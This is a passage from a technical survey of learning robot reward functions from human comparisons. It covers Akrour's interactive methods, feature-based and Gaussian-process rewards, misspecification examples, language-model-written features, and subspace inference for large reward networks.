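The expert's wrong answers became a problem as soon as Akrour and colleagues tried APRIL on a real robot, so their next method, called MAY in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, includes a model of these errors. Let $z$ be the true utility of the first run minus that of the second. If $|z|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the expert answers correctly. Otherwise, she prefers the first run with probability $\tfrac12 + z/(2\delta)$, so she chooses at random when the runs are equally good.

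Nobody knows $\delta$, and it may change as the expert gets tired or changes her mind. Akrour and colleagues let every answer have its own threshold, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum $M$. Averaging over the thresholds gives

$$P(\text{first run preferred}) = \frac12 + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \log\frac{M}{|z|}\right) \qquad \text{for } 0 < |z| \le M.$$

With $M = 0.5$, the expert picks the better run 76% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.1, 92% of the time when they differ by 0.25, and always when they differ by 0.5 or more. $M$ is easy to interpret because it has the same unit as utility. It is safer to set $M$ high, because a single mistake on a difference larger than $M$ gives the true utility a probability of zero, and no later answer can restore it.

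*Interactive Robot Education*, a longer treatment of the same approach by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, proves that the robot can ignore these errors when it chooses what to show, as long as it takes them into account when it learns from the answers. A mistake loses the difference in utility between the two runs, so the expected loss is this difference times the probability of a mistake. The expert rarely makes mistakes when the difference is large, and loses little by making them when it is small. The worst case is a difference of about $0.28M$, where the expert is wrong 18% of the time and the expected loss is $M/19.6$, or about 0.025 for $M = 0.5$.

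Akrour and colleagues also defend comparing each new run with the best earlier one. This halves what the expert has to watch, but the ideal pair may consist of two new runs. If the expert makes no mistakes, choosing the run with the highest expected utility first and then its best partner achieves at least 75% of the ideal pair's value. The best earlier run doesn't always have the highest expected utility, so the guarantee applies only roughly.

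### From a utility back to a policy

The newer methods represent the version space by thousands of sampled weight vectors, each weighted by how well it explains the answers, and average over them directly instead of using APRIL's two approximations. This works for the few features in their experiments, but with a thousand features they would need far more samples.

They also search for policies differently. A linear utility assigns a value to each state, so finding the best policy for one particular weight vector is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The robot uses this in four steps:

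1. It draws a weight vector from the current distribution.
2. It finds the best policy for that vector and computes the policy's average time shares.
3. It averages all the sampled weight vectors for which this behaviour beats the best run so far.
4. It finds the best policy for this average and repeats the third step until the score stops rising.

The expected utility of selection can't fall from one round to the next. The new behaviour is at least as good on average for the utilities that favoured the previous candidate, and for the other utilities the expert can still pick the earlier run.

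The search can get stuck. In the example with the unseen state, suppose the two candidates are the only behaviours available. If the first weight vector gives more weight to the wall than to the new state, the robot picks the run with more time at the wall. All consistent utilities rank this run above the best one so far, and it also scores highest under their average, so the search stops at 0.283. It reaches 0.304 only if the first vector gives more weight to the new state, which happens in a third of all draws. The robot therefore has to start the search many times, and with ten starts it misses the better run less than 2% of the time.

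Using average time shares can also underestimate a policy's expected utility of selection. Suppose a policy produces each of the two candidate runs half the time. The expected utility of selection averages 0.294 across the runs, but is only 0.273 for the policy's average behaviour, $(0.1,\ 0.7,\ 0.2)$. The score of the average behaviour is always a lower bound on the average score of the runs, because averaging hides the occasional run that would be worth showing.

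### Training a robot on the spot

Akrour and colleagues tried the 2013 method on the e-puck, a small wheeled robot with a low-resolution camera. It had to drive up to a stationary robot whose lights were on, as a swarm robot would before docking. They divided the camera image by hand into 16 states, 15 for combinations of distance and direction and one for "nothing in sight", and gave the robot five actions. A policy assigned one action to each state, which allows about 153 billion policies. The robot also received a model of how its actions change its state, so it could compute a good policy without trying policies out.

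After each demonstration of 80 time steps, the expert put the robot back at the start and gave feedback through the robot's proximity sensors. Touching the front meant the run was better than the best so far, touching the back meant it was worse, and touching the sides meant it was neither. After a "neither", the robot looks for utilities that score the two runs the same.

In all five repetitions, the robot reached its target after five answers. The experts were the authors themselves, and even they made a mistake in one repetition by preferring a run that spent much less time at the target. "Nothing in sight" then received the highest weight of all the states, which misled the robot, but it recovered one answer later.

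A simulated grid with 25 cells was harder. After 60 answers, only 75% of the runs had led to the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of samples, most of which became useless as answers accumulated. In *Interactive Robot Education*, they drew new samples when too few were left. They also suspect that the simulated expert contributed to the problem. It preferred whichever run reached the target first, regardless of whether the robot stayed there, so the robot kept exploring after it had found the target.

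### Programming by Feedback

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) presented the approach as a new way of programming, in which the user never writes code and only judges what the computer shows her. They tested it on four tasks.

| Task | How the computer found policies | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid with 25 cells | planning with a model estimated from 1,000 random moves | 30 |
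| Nao, a 58 cm humanoid robot, reaching a target pose | planning with a model estimated from 1,000 random moves | 10 with 13 states, 24 with 20 states |
| Simulated pole on a cart | least-squares policy iteration, a standard algorithm | 2 |
| Simulated bicycle | CMA-ES over 210 network weights | 15 |

Only the bicycle task uses a hybrid approach like APRIL's, which searches over neural network weights but learns a utility on behaviour. In preliminary tests, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had failed to produce a decent controller from the learned utility.

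Akrour and colleagues compare these numbers with about 15 questions for the pole and 20 for the bicycle in Wilson and colleagues' work. They attribute the improvement on the bicycle to learning a utility on trajectories, which has about a fifth as many parameters as Wilson and colleagues' policies. But the trajectories being compared also differed. Wilson and colleagues asked about short ones, whereas a bicycle run in Akrour and colleagues' experiment could last 30,000 steps. Most of the bicycle comparisons were easy because the bicycles either fell within 300 steps or stayed up until the end.

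The results also depended heavily on the features. The pole task had nine, each measuring how close the system stayed to one combination of angle and speed. One of these combinations was near equilibrium, so the computer mainly had to find out which of the nine the user liked. The grid task had a separate feature for every cell, with nothing to indicate which cells were neighbours, and Akrour and colleagues blame this for the slow progress there.

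In the grid, Akrour and colleagues varied both the simulated user's tendency to make mistakes and the computer's assumption about that tendency. The most surprising result was that a competent user made more mistakes when the computer assumed too high a tendency than when it assumed the correct one. A computer that assumes the user is error-prone learns less from each answer, so it keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. These users were programs that followed the noise model exactly, so real users might react differently. However, Akrour and colleagues note on the paper's poster that all the experts, including themselves, made mistakes.

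### Letting the preference model override the policy

*APRIL* also proposes controllers that would make the two representations less distinct. The neural network would choose the robot's actions by default, but in some sensorimotor states the robot would reconsider the choice in light of the expert's preferences. Akrour and colleagues called these controllers hybrid policies and hoped they would combine quick reactions with deliberation.

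Choosing actions by the utility weights of sensorimotor states would let a robot correct its behaviour in one situation without changing the network weights, which affect its behaviour everywhere. Sensorimotor states include the motor commands, so "wall ahead, driving fast" and "wall ahead, turning" can have different utility weights, and the robot could choose the action with the higher-weighted state. But it would ignore what happens next, and a turn with a high weight may lead into a corner. To anticipate this, the robot would need a model of its environment, which APRIL was designed to do without. States that the expert has never seen also have a weight of zero, so the preferences give no guidance there.

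The proposal appears to have no published implementation. The 2013 papers and *Programming by Feedback* don't mention it, even among their plans for future research. Their e-puck and grid experiments went further in one respect, because the robot computed its entire policy from the learned utility and a model of its environment, leaving no separate network to override.

*APRIL* also raises the idea that an expert may dislike a long run because of one short part of it, and that the robot would learn faster if it could identify that part. This idea returns in all the later papers, again as future work. *Programming by Feedback* describes a hypothetical robot that asks whether the user disliked its dancing or its running.

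### The programme in 2024

In his 2024 talk, Akrour still presents the expected utility of selection as a principled way to choose questions, but he says it is hard to use with large neural networks because every question requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem, which can take hours or days and may fail. Most methods with neural rewards therefore choose questions from runs already stored.

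He also describes a simpler alternative called posterior sampling. The computer draws two reward functions from its current distribution, finds the best policy for each, and shows the user one run of each policy. Researchers have proved that a version of this method finds the policy the user likes best. Another version reuses a policy from the previous question, so it has to find only one new policy each time.

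Akrour's current project applies this work to farming instead of swarms. In a crop-growth simulator, a program decides when to plant and how much to water and fertilise. Farmers weigh yield, cost and pollution differently, so a single reward function would not suit them all. Current neural methods need 500 or more judgements, which Akrour expects would be too many for farmers. The project was new at the time of the talk, and its PhD student had started the month before.

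Akrour raises the possibility of returning to preferences over the parameters themselves when a policy has a form that people can read, such as a list of points through which a robot arm must pass. A user could then correct the policy directly, for instance by moving a point or naming an action to avoid in a certain situation, without having to judge it from a demonstration.

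## Rewards built on features that people or language models name

Akrour's idea of a policy that people can read and correct can also be applied to rewards, by giving their features names. The features in his early work were unnamed clusters that robots found in their own logs, so a user couldn't easily tell from the weights what a robot had learned. A person or a language model can instead supply meaningful features, such as speed or the distance to an obstacle. Comparisons determine the weight of each feature, and a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm searches separately for a policy with a high score.

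A reward built on four features has only four weights to learn, and the user can check them one by one, but a person or language model must first think of the right features.

### Linear driving rewards

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this design for a simulated car. The computer generated the two trajectories in each question, on roads with other moving vehicles, and made sure that they obeyed the car's dynamics. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) described each trajectory in a later driving simulation by four features: distance to the other car, speed, heading angle and distance to the nearest lane centre.

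Sadigh and colleagues choose questions by "volume removal". The learner keeps a probability distribution over weight vectors $w$, and an answer lowers the probability of every vector that made this answer unlikely. If the possible answers are A and B, the shares that they remove are

$$\mathbb{E}_w[1-P(A\mid w)] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_w[1-P(B\mid w)].$$

The computer looks for a pair of trajectories for which either answer would rule out a large share of the possible rewards, making the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. In the driving simulation, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own trajectories.

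Bıyık and colleagues point out that volume removal can give a useless question the best possible score. The two shares always add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed ½. A question that compares two copies of the same trajectory reaches this maximum, because every weight vector gives each answer a probability of ½.

Bıyık and colleagues avoid this by choosing the question with the largest information gain,

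$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_U\big[H(q\mid U)\big],$$

where $q$ is the answer, $U$ is the unknown utility and $H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Two identical trajectories now score $1 - 1 = 0$. The second term also favours questions that people find easy. Suppose two utilities are equally likely. If one predicts answer A with 98% probability and the other predicts B with 98%, the question is worth 0.86 bits. If they predict A and B with only 60% each, it is worth 0.03 bits, since the person will be close to guessing whichever utility is hers.

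### What a missing feature does to the weights

Rewards that leave something out can produce absurd behaviour. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that earns reward for speed and spins in circles. A designer chose that reward, but learning a reward from comparisons can't prevent such errors if the list of features is incomplete.

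Suppose a person judges a car by its speed and its clearance from obstacles, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and her true utility is speed plus twice the clearance. The learner's reward includes only speed. Near an obstacle, she compares a fast run with speed 1 and clearance 0, which has a utility of 1, to a slow run with speed 0 and clearance 1, which has a utility of 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, she picks the fast run 27% of the time. A reward based only on speed can match this rate only if the weight on speed is −1, although the true weight is +1.

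More comparisons don't correct the weight. Its standard error falls from about 0.23 after 100 comparisons to 0.02 after 10,000, so the estimate settles more tightly around the wrong value. If some of the pairs come from an open road, where clearance doesn't differ, the estimate depends on the proportion of those pairs.

| Share of pairs near an obstacle | How often she picks the faster run | Learned weight on speed |
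|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | +1.00 |
| 20% | 64% | +0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 36% | −0.57 |
| 100% | 27% | −1.00 |

The person wants the same thing in every row, but the learned weight differs because the questions were about different roads. No single weight is right for every road. With a weight of −1 the car drives slowly along an empty road, and with +1 it drives fast past obstacles. This is a simple case of **misspecification**, in which no reward in the chosen class equals the true one.

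Adding clearance to the list is necessary but not always enough. In every pair near the obstacle, the faster run loses as much clearance as it gains in speed, so these answers only determine that the weight on speed minus the weight on clearance is −1. Speed and clearance weights of 1 and 2 fit, and so do 5 and 6. The learner also needs pairs from the open road, which determine the weight on speed separately.

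### Rewards that are not linear

A reward can also be wrong when the features are complete but the formula that combines them is too rigid. Bıyık and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, so the reward can be any reasonably smooth function of the features. Because only differences in reward matter, they fix the reward at zero for one arbitrary point in feature space.

They tested this with a robot arm that plays a kind of mini-golf. The robot controls the speed and angle of its shot, which are also the reward's two features. A linear reward can't peak at a medium value of either feature, so the best shot under it always lies near a corner of the area the robot can reach. The linear utility on the maze robot's network weights has the same limitation. A linear reward would need extra features, such as the distance to each target, to represent every possible ranking of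 the eight targets.

Ten users gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no access to the scores or the target locations. It asked each user 15 questions per method, and five more random questions served as a test.

| Reward and choice of questions | Correct predictions | User's rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
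| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The test sets contain only 50 answers in total, so the percentages are rough. The problem with the linear reward is clearer in the users' ratings. The linear reward predicted answers as accurately as the Gaussian process with random questions, but the optimiser then picked the extreme shot that the linear reward scored highest, and users disliked that shot unless their favourite target was near an edge.

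In simulations with up to 200 questions, a linear reward model learned faster than a Gaussian process when the true reward was linear, though the Gaussian process caught up. When the true reward was quadratic, the linear model's results varied widely. With the Gaussian process, the designers also did not have to fine-tune the features, for example by finding the right curve to convert distance into danger.

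A Gaussian process doesn't solve the problem of the car, though. With speed as its only input, it would learn from the pairs near the obstacle that fast is worse than slow, as the linear reward did. The method also works only with a few features, because the computation becomes heavy as their number grows. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to design the features, and they consider it unrealistic to use the raw trajectory instead.

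### Teaching a feature to the robot

If a person notices that a feature is missing but can't write a formula for it, she can teach it by example. She might guide a robot arm from a position where the feature is strong, such as right above a laptop, to one where it is weak. If she moves the arm steadily, the feature should be stronger in each state than in any later one. A path of 20 states then gives 190 ordered pairs, while a comparison of two whole trajectories gives only one. The 190 pairs are enough for a small neural network to start learning the feature.

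*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) distinguishes explicit, named features from encodings that a network learns implicitly, for example from human judgements of similarity. People can judge that two behaviours are alike without naming a feature, which is useful when they can't put into words what they care about. However, users can't tell what each number in an implicit encoding means, as they could with named features.

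### Features that depend on context

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues address a subtler omission, in which the right feature is on the list but matters only in some situations. For example, a robot needs to keep its distance from a stove only when the stove is hot. Adding the stove's temperature as another linear feature doesn't capture this, because in a weighted sum of distance and temperature, an extra centimetre of distance is worth the same at every temperature.

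Their solution is to put a small neural network between each feature and the reward. The network takes the feature $\phi_i(s)$ and the full state $s$ and returns a calibrated feature $\phi_i'(s)$ between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features:

$$r(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i'(s).$$

For instance, the network might learn $\phi' = 1 - \text{heat}\times(1-\text{distance})$, where heat and distance both range from 0 to 1. Then $\phi'$ is 1 at any distance when the stove is cold, and equals the distance when the stove is fully hot. The weight $w_i$ still represents how much the person cares about safety compared with other aims, and does not change with the temperature.

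To train these networks, the robot shows a person two states and asks in which one it better respects a single feature, such as distance from the laptop. The person might choose a state with an empty mug over one with a full mug right beside the laptop. They can also answer that there is no difference, which is correct for any two distances from the stove when it is off. Such ties count ten times as much in training because they show where the feature is irrelevant.

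Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. Each task had three features, and each state consisted of 23 numbers. The robot wasn't told which numbers, such as the block's weight, changed a feature's importance. With 5 to 10 ordinary preference questions, the learned rewards were up to 15% more accurate than those of the best competing method. The competing methods learned a shared representation from preferences on up to 50 training tasks.

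The robot needed few preference questions, but it first asked 100 questions about features when context affected one feature, and 300 when context affected all three. The competing methods received the same number of preparatory questions, so the comparison is fair, although 100 questions across 50 training tasks gave them only two per task. The advantage over these methods was smaller when context affected all three features.

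A study with 12 people tested the questions about features but not the rewards. Each person answered 50 practice questions and 100 about each of two features. They rated the calibrated features as closer to what they wanted than the uncalibrated ones, even after only 25 questions, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100. The study used a few discrete contexts. In the simulations, where contexts varied continuously, randomly chosen questions sometimes missed important cases, and the networks didn't fully learn that distance is irrelevant when the stove is off.

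### Questions about poorly taught features

In the car example, the learner had to see an open road before it could separate speed from clearance. *Asking Smarter Questions* automates this kind of correction for robots that have already watched a few demonstrations. A person who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug away from the laptop every time but give little thought to people nearby. An ordinary learner would conclude that she doesn't mind the mug being close to people, and would waste its first questions correcting this error.

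An earlier method by the same group detects such neglected features from their variance across the demonstrations, and a language model flags features irrelevant to the task. The new method uses both results to adjust the learner's initial beliefs.

| Feature | Diagnosis | Initial belief about its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | well taught | the estimate from the demonstrations |
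| Distance to a person | neglected | no information, so any value is equally plausible |
| Distance to an apple | irrelevant | close to zero |

From then on, the robot picks the questions with the largest information gain. Almost all its uncertainty concerns the neglected feature, so it shows pairs of trajectories that differ in their distance to people. It can also tell the user to focus on this feature. Its model of her answers then uses attention coefficients to leave all other features out of the calculation.

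In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations on each of two tasks, and the demonstrations neglected one or two features. Averaged over 20 configurations, the adjusted beliefs raised the reward of the selected trajectories by 13.0% after five questions and by 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain, 30.8% after four questions, came from a configuration in which the robot carried a utensil past a person and the demonstrations neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. When the method mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded a good estimate of its weight and had to learn the weight again.

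Telling the user which feature to consider can cause a different error. Suppose the person in the car example compares the two runs near the obstacle, and the computer asks her to consider only clearance. If she complies, she prefers the slow run 88% of the time, and the learner correctly infers a weight of 2. If she keeps balancing clearance against speed, she prefers it only 73% of the time, and the learner infers a weight of 1. Even if she complies perfectly, her answers give no information about how she trades clearance off against the other features. In the simulations with one neglected feature, performance with these instructions peaked after a few questions and then declined.

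Twelve people tested the method on a simulated coffee task with ten questions per round. The adjusted beliefs and the instructions each improved the learned reward significantly, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. However, the researchers told the participants what the robot should care about and gave the method a perfect diagnosis. The study therefore shows that people can convey a reward they are given, but it doesn't test the method on their own preferences or with a wrong diagnosis. Participants found the questions easier with instructions but didn't clearly prefer them, and one said they liked balancing the features without guidance.

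The method requires a list that already contains every relevant feature. It can show that a robot has too little information about the distance to people only if someone has included that distance in the list.

### Reasons attached to comparisons

Users can also name the relevant feature themselves after each choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) proposed adding questions about features to comparisons of driving trajectories. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated off-road robot. After choosing between two runs, the annotator ticks one or more reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoother motion.

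Their reward model is a neural network with two outputs. One scores each step from hand-designed features, including the distance to the goal and the smallest distance to an obstacle. The other predicts which reasons the annotator ticked for the preferred run. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{reason}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{reg}},$$

where the first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and the second measures errors in the predicted reasons. The third term, a regulariser, penalises large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on an ordinary task reward plus $\lambda$ times the learned reward.

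Nayak and colleagues collected 350 comparisons with reasons and trained the model with and without each extra term. Three people compared the resulting runs without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Training of the reward model | Success, $\lambda=0.1$ | Success, $\lambda=0.2$ | Blind preference, $\lambda=0.1$ | Blind preference, $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
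| With reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| With regulariser | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the comparisons clearly improved the results, but the regulariser did at least as well without extra work for the annotators. Adding reasons to the regulariser raised the success rate in one setting and lowered it in the other, though the robot kept more distance from obstacles with both terms than with either alone. The differences were small compared with the variation between runs at $\lambda=0.1$, but clearer at $\lambda=0.2$.

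The design of the network may explain why the reasons added so little. The two outputs share their first layer, but nothing links "safe clearance" to a positive weight on the distance to obstacles, so a reason can change the reward only through the shared layer. Reasons might be more useful for finding missing features. If annotators keep ticking a reason that the network can't predict from its inputs, the list of features probably lacks one for that reason. Nayak and colleagues didn't test this use.

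### Features written by language models

Language models can now write the list of features too. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) have two language models hold a structured conversation, one as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator. The models receive a description of the task and the available measurements. They discuss what people might care about, discard what the measurements can't capture and write the remaining features as short Python functions. For pandemic lockdowns, the features might include the share of the population in a critical condition and the strictness of the rules.

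The models also estimate the range of each feature's total over a trajectory. The method then makes up trajectories by drawing a random value for each feature from its range. A question might compare few critical cases under a strict lockdown with more under looser rules. The two trajectories in a question differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. From many random pairs, the method picks one on which the reward functions that fit the answers so far disagree most. It never runs a policy while learning the reward, which helps when trials are dangerous or a simulator is slow.

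Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 means no relationship. In one version, a language model read a realistic description of the objectives and answered the questions. This scored 0.85 for the first insulin reward, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the whole reward function from the same description. If there were no ties, these scores mean that about 93% and 64% of pairs were in the right order. The two methods were nearly equal for the second traffic reward, at 0.95 and 0.94, and the new method did worse for the first.

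Drawing imagined trajectories from the raw measurements instead of the generated features gave much worse results. This supports using a short list of meaningful features, since the pandemic task alone has 312 measurements.

No person answered any of the questions. In the other version, a program answered them according to the true reward, but that reward applies only to real trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore fitted a substitute that scores feature totals, using the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for the test. The substitute's answers may thus contain information about the test that a human judge wouldn't have. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge trajectories that may be physically impossible, and suggest that a study with domain experts could answer this.

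Imagined trajectories also change the effect of a missing feature. In the car example, the computer could have the person compare two runs that differ only in speed, with no road in view. If she assumed everything else was equal, she would prefer the faster run, and the learner would find the correct weight of +1. But the reward would still lack a clearance feature, so the car would speed past obstacles. With real trajectories, her reluctance near obstacles would at least have lowered the weight on speed.

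### Human effort besides comparisons

These methods need very different numbers of comparisons, but they also need other kinds of human input.

| Method | Comparisons | Other input | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, Bıyık and colleagues | 15 | two hand-picked features | 10 people |
| Calibrated features, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 5–10 | 100 or 300 questions about features, and a list of basic features | a program |
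| Adjusted beliefs, *Asking Smarter Questions* | 4–10 | ten demonstrations and a list of features | a program, then 12 people in a simplified test |
| Reason labels, Nayak and colleagues | 350 | reasons for every choice, hand-designed features and a task reward | human annotators |
| Generated features, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 1,000–2,000 | descriptions of the task and its measurements | a program or a language model |

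The table doesn't include the time designers spend thinking of, testing and fixing features, which none of these studies measured. Generated features should reduce this work the most, but the method requires answers to many questions. At 20 seconds each, a person would need more than five hours to answer 1,000.

Demonstrations take more physical effort than comparisons. *Asking Smarter Questions* reports the workload of its participants alongside that of another group, who had corrected a robot by moving its arm. On a standard questionnaire scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Without the physical part, the overall workload was almost the same, at 20.1 and 22.7, and there is no good evidence that comparisons were mentally easier.

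The questions about features in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study also took time. Sessions lasted 70 to 90 minutes for 250 questions, or roughly 20 seconds per question including instructions and ratings. The study's main result is that calibrated features need a tenth as many preference questions as the competing methods to reach the same accuracy. If this meant 10 questions instead of 100, and each method also needed 100 preparatory questions, the totals would be 110 and 200, so the saving for a single task would be 45% rather than 90%.

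Preparation is more worthwhile when the robot can reuse it. Over ten tasks with the same features, the totals would be 200 and 1,100. Reuse across people is less certain. When Forsey-Smerek and colleagues asked how a utensil's sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, six of the 12 participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five different variations. A robot that learned this feature from the six who agreed would still have to question the other six.

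## Learning large reward networks from few comparisons

Christiano and colleagues trained their reward network on raw observations instead of a list of features. The network had to learn from the comparisons which aspects of the observations matter and how much, so we would expect it to need far more comparisons than a reward with four weights.

### Rewards from raw observations

Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per task to train policies on eight simulated robot tasks, and these policies nearly matched ones trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually 50% to 100% as useful as answers from an error-free program. On a four-legged walker, human answers were more useful than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so this is weak evidence about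 how human and program answers compare.

Seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, and the results varied more. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score. A car that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but people preferred any progress towards overtaking. The backflip took 900 comparisons.

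The true rewards in the robot tasks were simple, at most quadratic in distances, positions and velocities, which may be why a few hundred answers were enough. To keep the network from just memorising the answers, Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37% of the comparisons as a check and adjusted the penalty on large weights until the loss on these was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

The learned reward was reliable only for behaviour similar to what people had compared. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The researchers therefore kept asking for comparisons as the policy changed.

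Five hours of labelling for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. But reducing it matters more if the answers must come from one particular user, who may not have five hours to spare. Later methods keep the large network and use the comparisons to determine only a small part of it.

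### A subspace of the network's parameters

Choosing comparisons well could reduce the number needed, but it requires estimating where the learner is still uncertain. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward networks and asked people to compare clips for which the networks' predictions differed. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing comparisons at random.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a probability distribution over the parameters of a single network instead. Their reward network has two hidden layers of 64 units. For a robot whose state consists of 17 numbers, that makes 5,377 parameters, and a bell-shaped distribution over all of them needs a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore allow the parameters $\theta$ to vary in only 200 directions:

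$$\theta = \theta_* + A z.$$

Here $\theta_*$ is a fixed starting point, $z$ is a vector of 200 numbers, and each column of the matrix $A$ is one direction in parameter space. The covariance matrix of $z$ has only 40,000 entries.

They find the subspace in three steps:

1. They train the full network on eight warm-up comparisons for 420 small steps.
2. They discard the first 20 versions of the network and keep every second one after that, which leaves 200 snapshots. The last version becomes $\theta_*$.
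3. They apply a singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions that together account for the differences between the snapshots. These become the columns of $A$.

Eight comparisons provide little data for finding 200 directions. If the reward were linear in its parameters, training on eight comparisons could move those parameters in at most eight independent directions. A neural network's gradients change direction as its parameters change, so its snapshots spread over more than eight directions, but many of the 200 probably reflect only tiny movements.

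Random directions also work. In a test on one walking task, the snapshots gave better results in small subspaces, but random directions caught up as the subspace grew and sometimes did better. Geometry helps explain why random directions work. If a task fixes one direction in a three-dimensional parameter space, the good networks form a plane, and almost every line crosses it. If the task fixes two directions, the good networks form a line, which a random line almost certainly misses but almost every plane crosses. A random subspace therefore needs roughly one dimension for each direction the task fixes (the total is the task's effective dimension), however many parameters the network has.

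### Updating the network one answer at a time

The learner starts with a bell-shaped distribution over $z$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. Engineers use such filters to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is $z$ and the measurement is the person's answer $y$, which is 1 if she prefers the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. The filter replaces the curved Bradley–Terry probability $p$ with a straight line around the current estimate. The slope of this line is

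$$G = p(1-p)\,\nabla_z\big[U(\tau^1) - U(\tau^2)\big],$$

where $U$ is the sum of the network's rewards along a trajectory. In its simplest form, the update is

$$K = \frac{\Sigma G^{\top}}{G\Sigma G^{\top} + v}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y-p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K G \Sigma.$$

The constant $v$ is the assumed noise in the answers. The gain $K$ sets how far a wrong prediction moves the estimate.

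Suppose $z$ has only one direction, and raising it by 1 increases the first trajectory's lead by 8. In Zhou and Biyik's settings, the initial variance of $z$ and $v$ are both 0.07.

| Predicted probability of choosing the first trajectory | Actual choice | Change in $z$ | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | first | +0.20 | 0.014 |
| 98% | first | +0.003 | 0.068 |
| 98% | second | −0.15 | 0.068 |

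The answer to a toss-up removes 80% of the variance, while an answer that the learner expected changes almost nothing. A surprising answer moves the estimate less than the answer to the toss-up did, because the curve is nearly flat at 98%. This limits the damage from a careless answer but also makes the learner slow to correct a confident mistake. Zhou and Biyik recompute the straight line five times per answer, so their updates differ somewhat from these.

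The filter uses each answer only once. To choose the next question, the learner draws 100 networks from the distribution and uses them to estimate the information gain of the pairs in a pool of 150,000. Bıyık and colleagues had used information gain as the criterion for rewards with a few features.

### Tests on twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded robot trajectories. The tasks include walking, navigating mazes and twirling a pen with a robotic hand. A program answered the questions, and 5–15% of its answers were wrong. They gave each learner the eight warm-up comparisons and 60 more, and measured how well it predicted the answers to 3,000 test questions. The table shows differences in average performance over the whole learning process.

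| Method | What represents the uncertainty | Gain from chosen over random questions | Subspace method's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace method | 200 directions in parameter space | 0.01 | – |
| Ensemble | five separately trained networks | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | one network with random weights switched off | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| Laplace approximation | a bell curve around the fitted network | 0.04 | 0.21 |
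| Last-layer sampling | many versions of the last layer | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The subspace method did at least as well as every alternative, but its choice of questions contributed little to this result. The gain of 0.01 over random questions was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The version with random questions already predicted well, so there was less room for improvement.

When questions were chosen by disagreement, the subspace method did much worse than with random questions on two tasks, a large maze and the pen task with recordings from a human operator. Zhou and Biyik don't explain why. One possible reason is that the sampled networks disagree most about trajectories of nearly equal value, and the answers to those questions are mostly noise. The information gain criterion avoids such questions.

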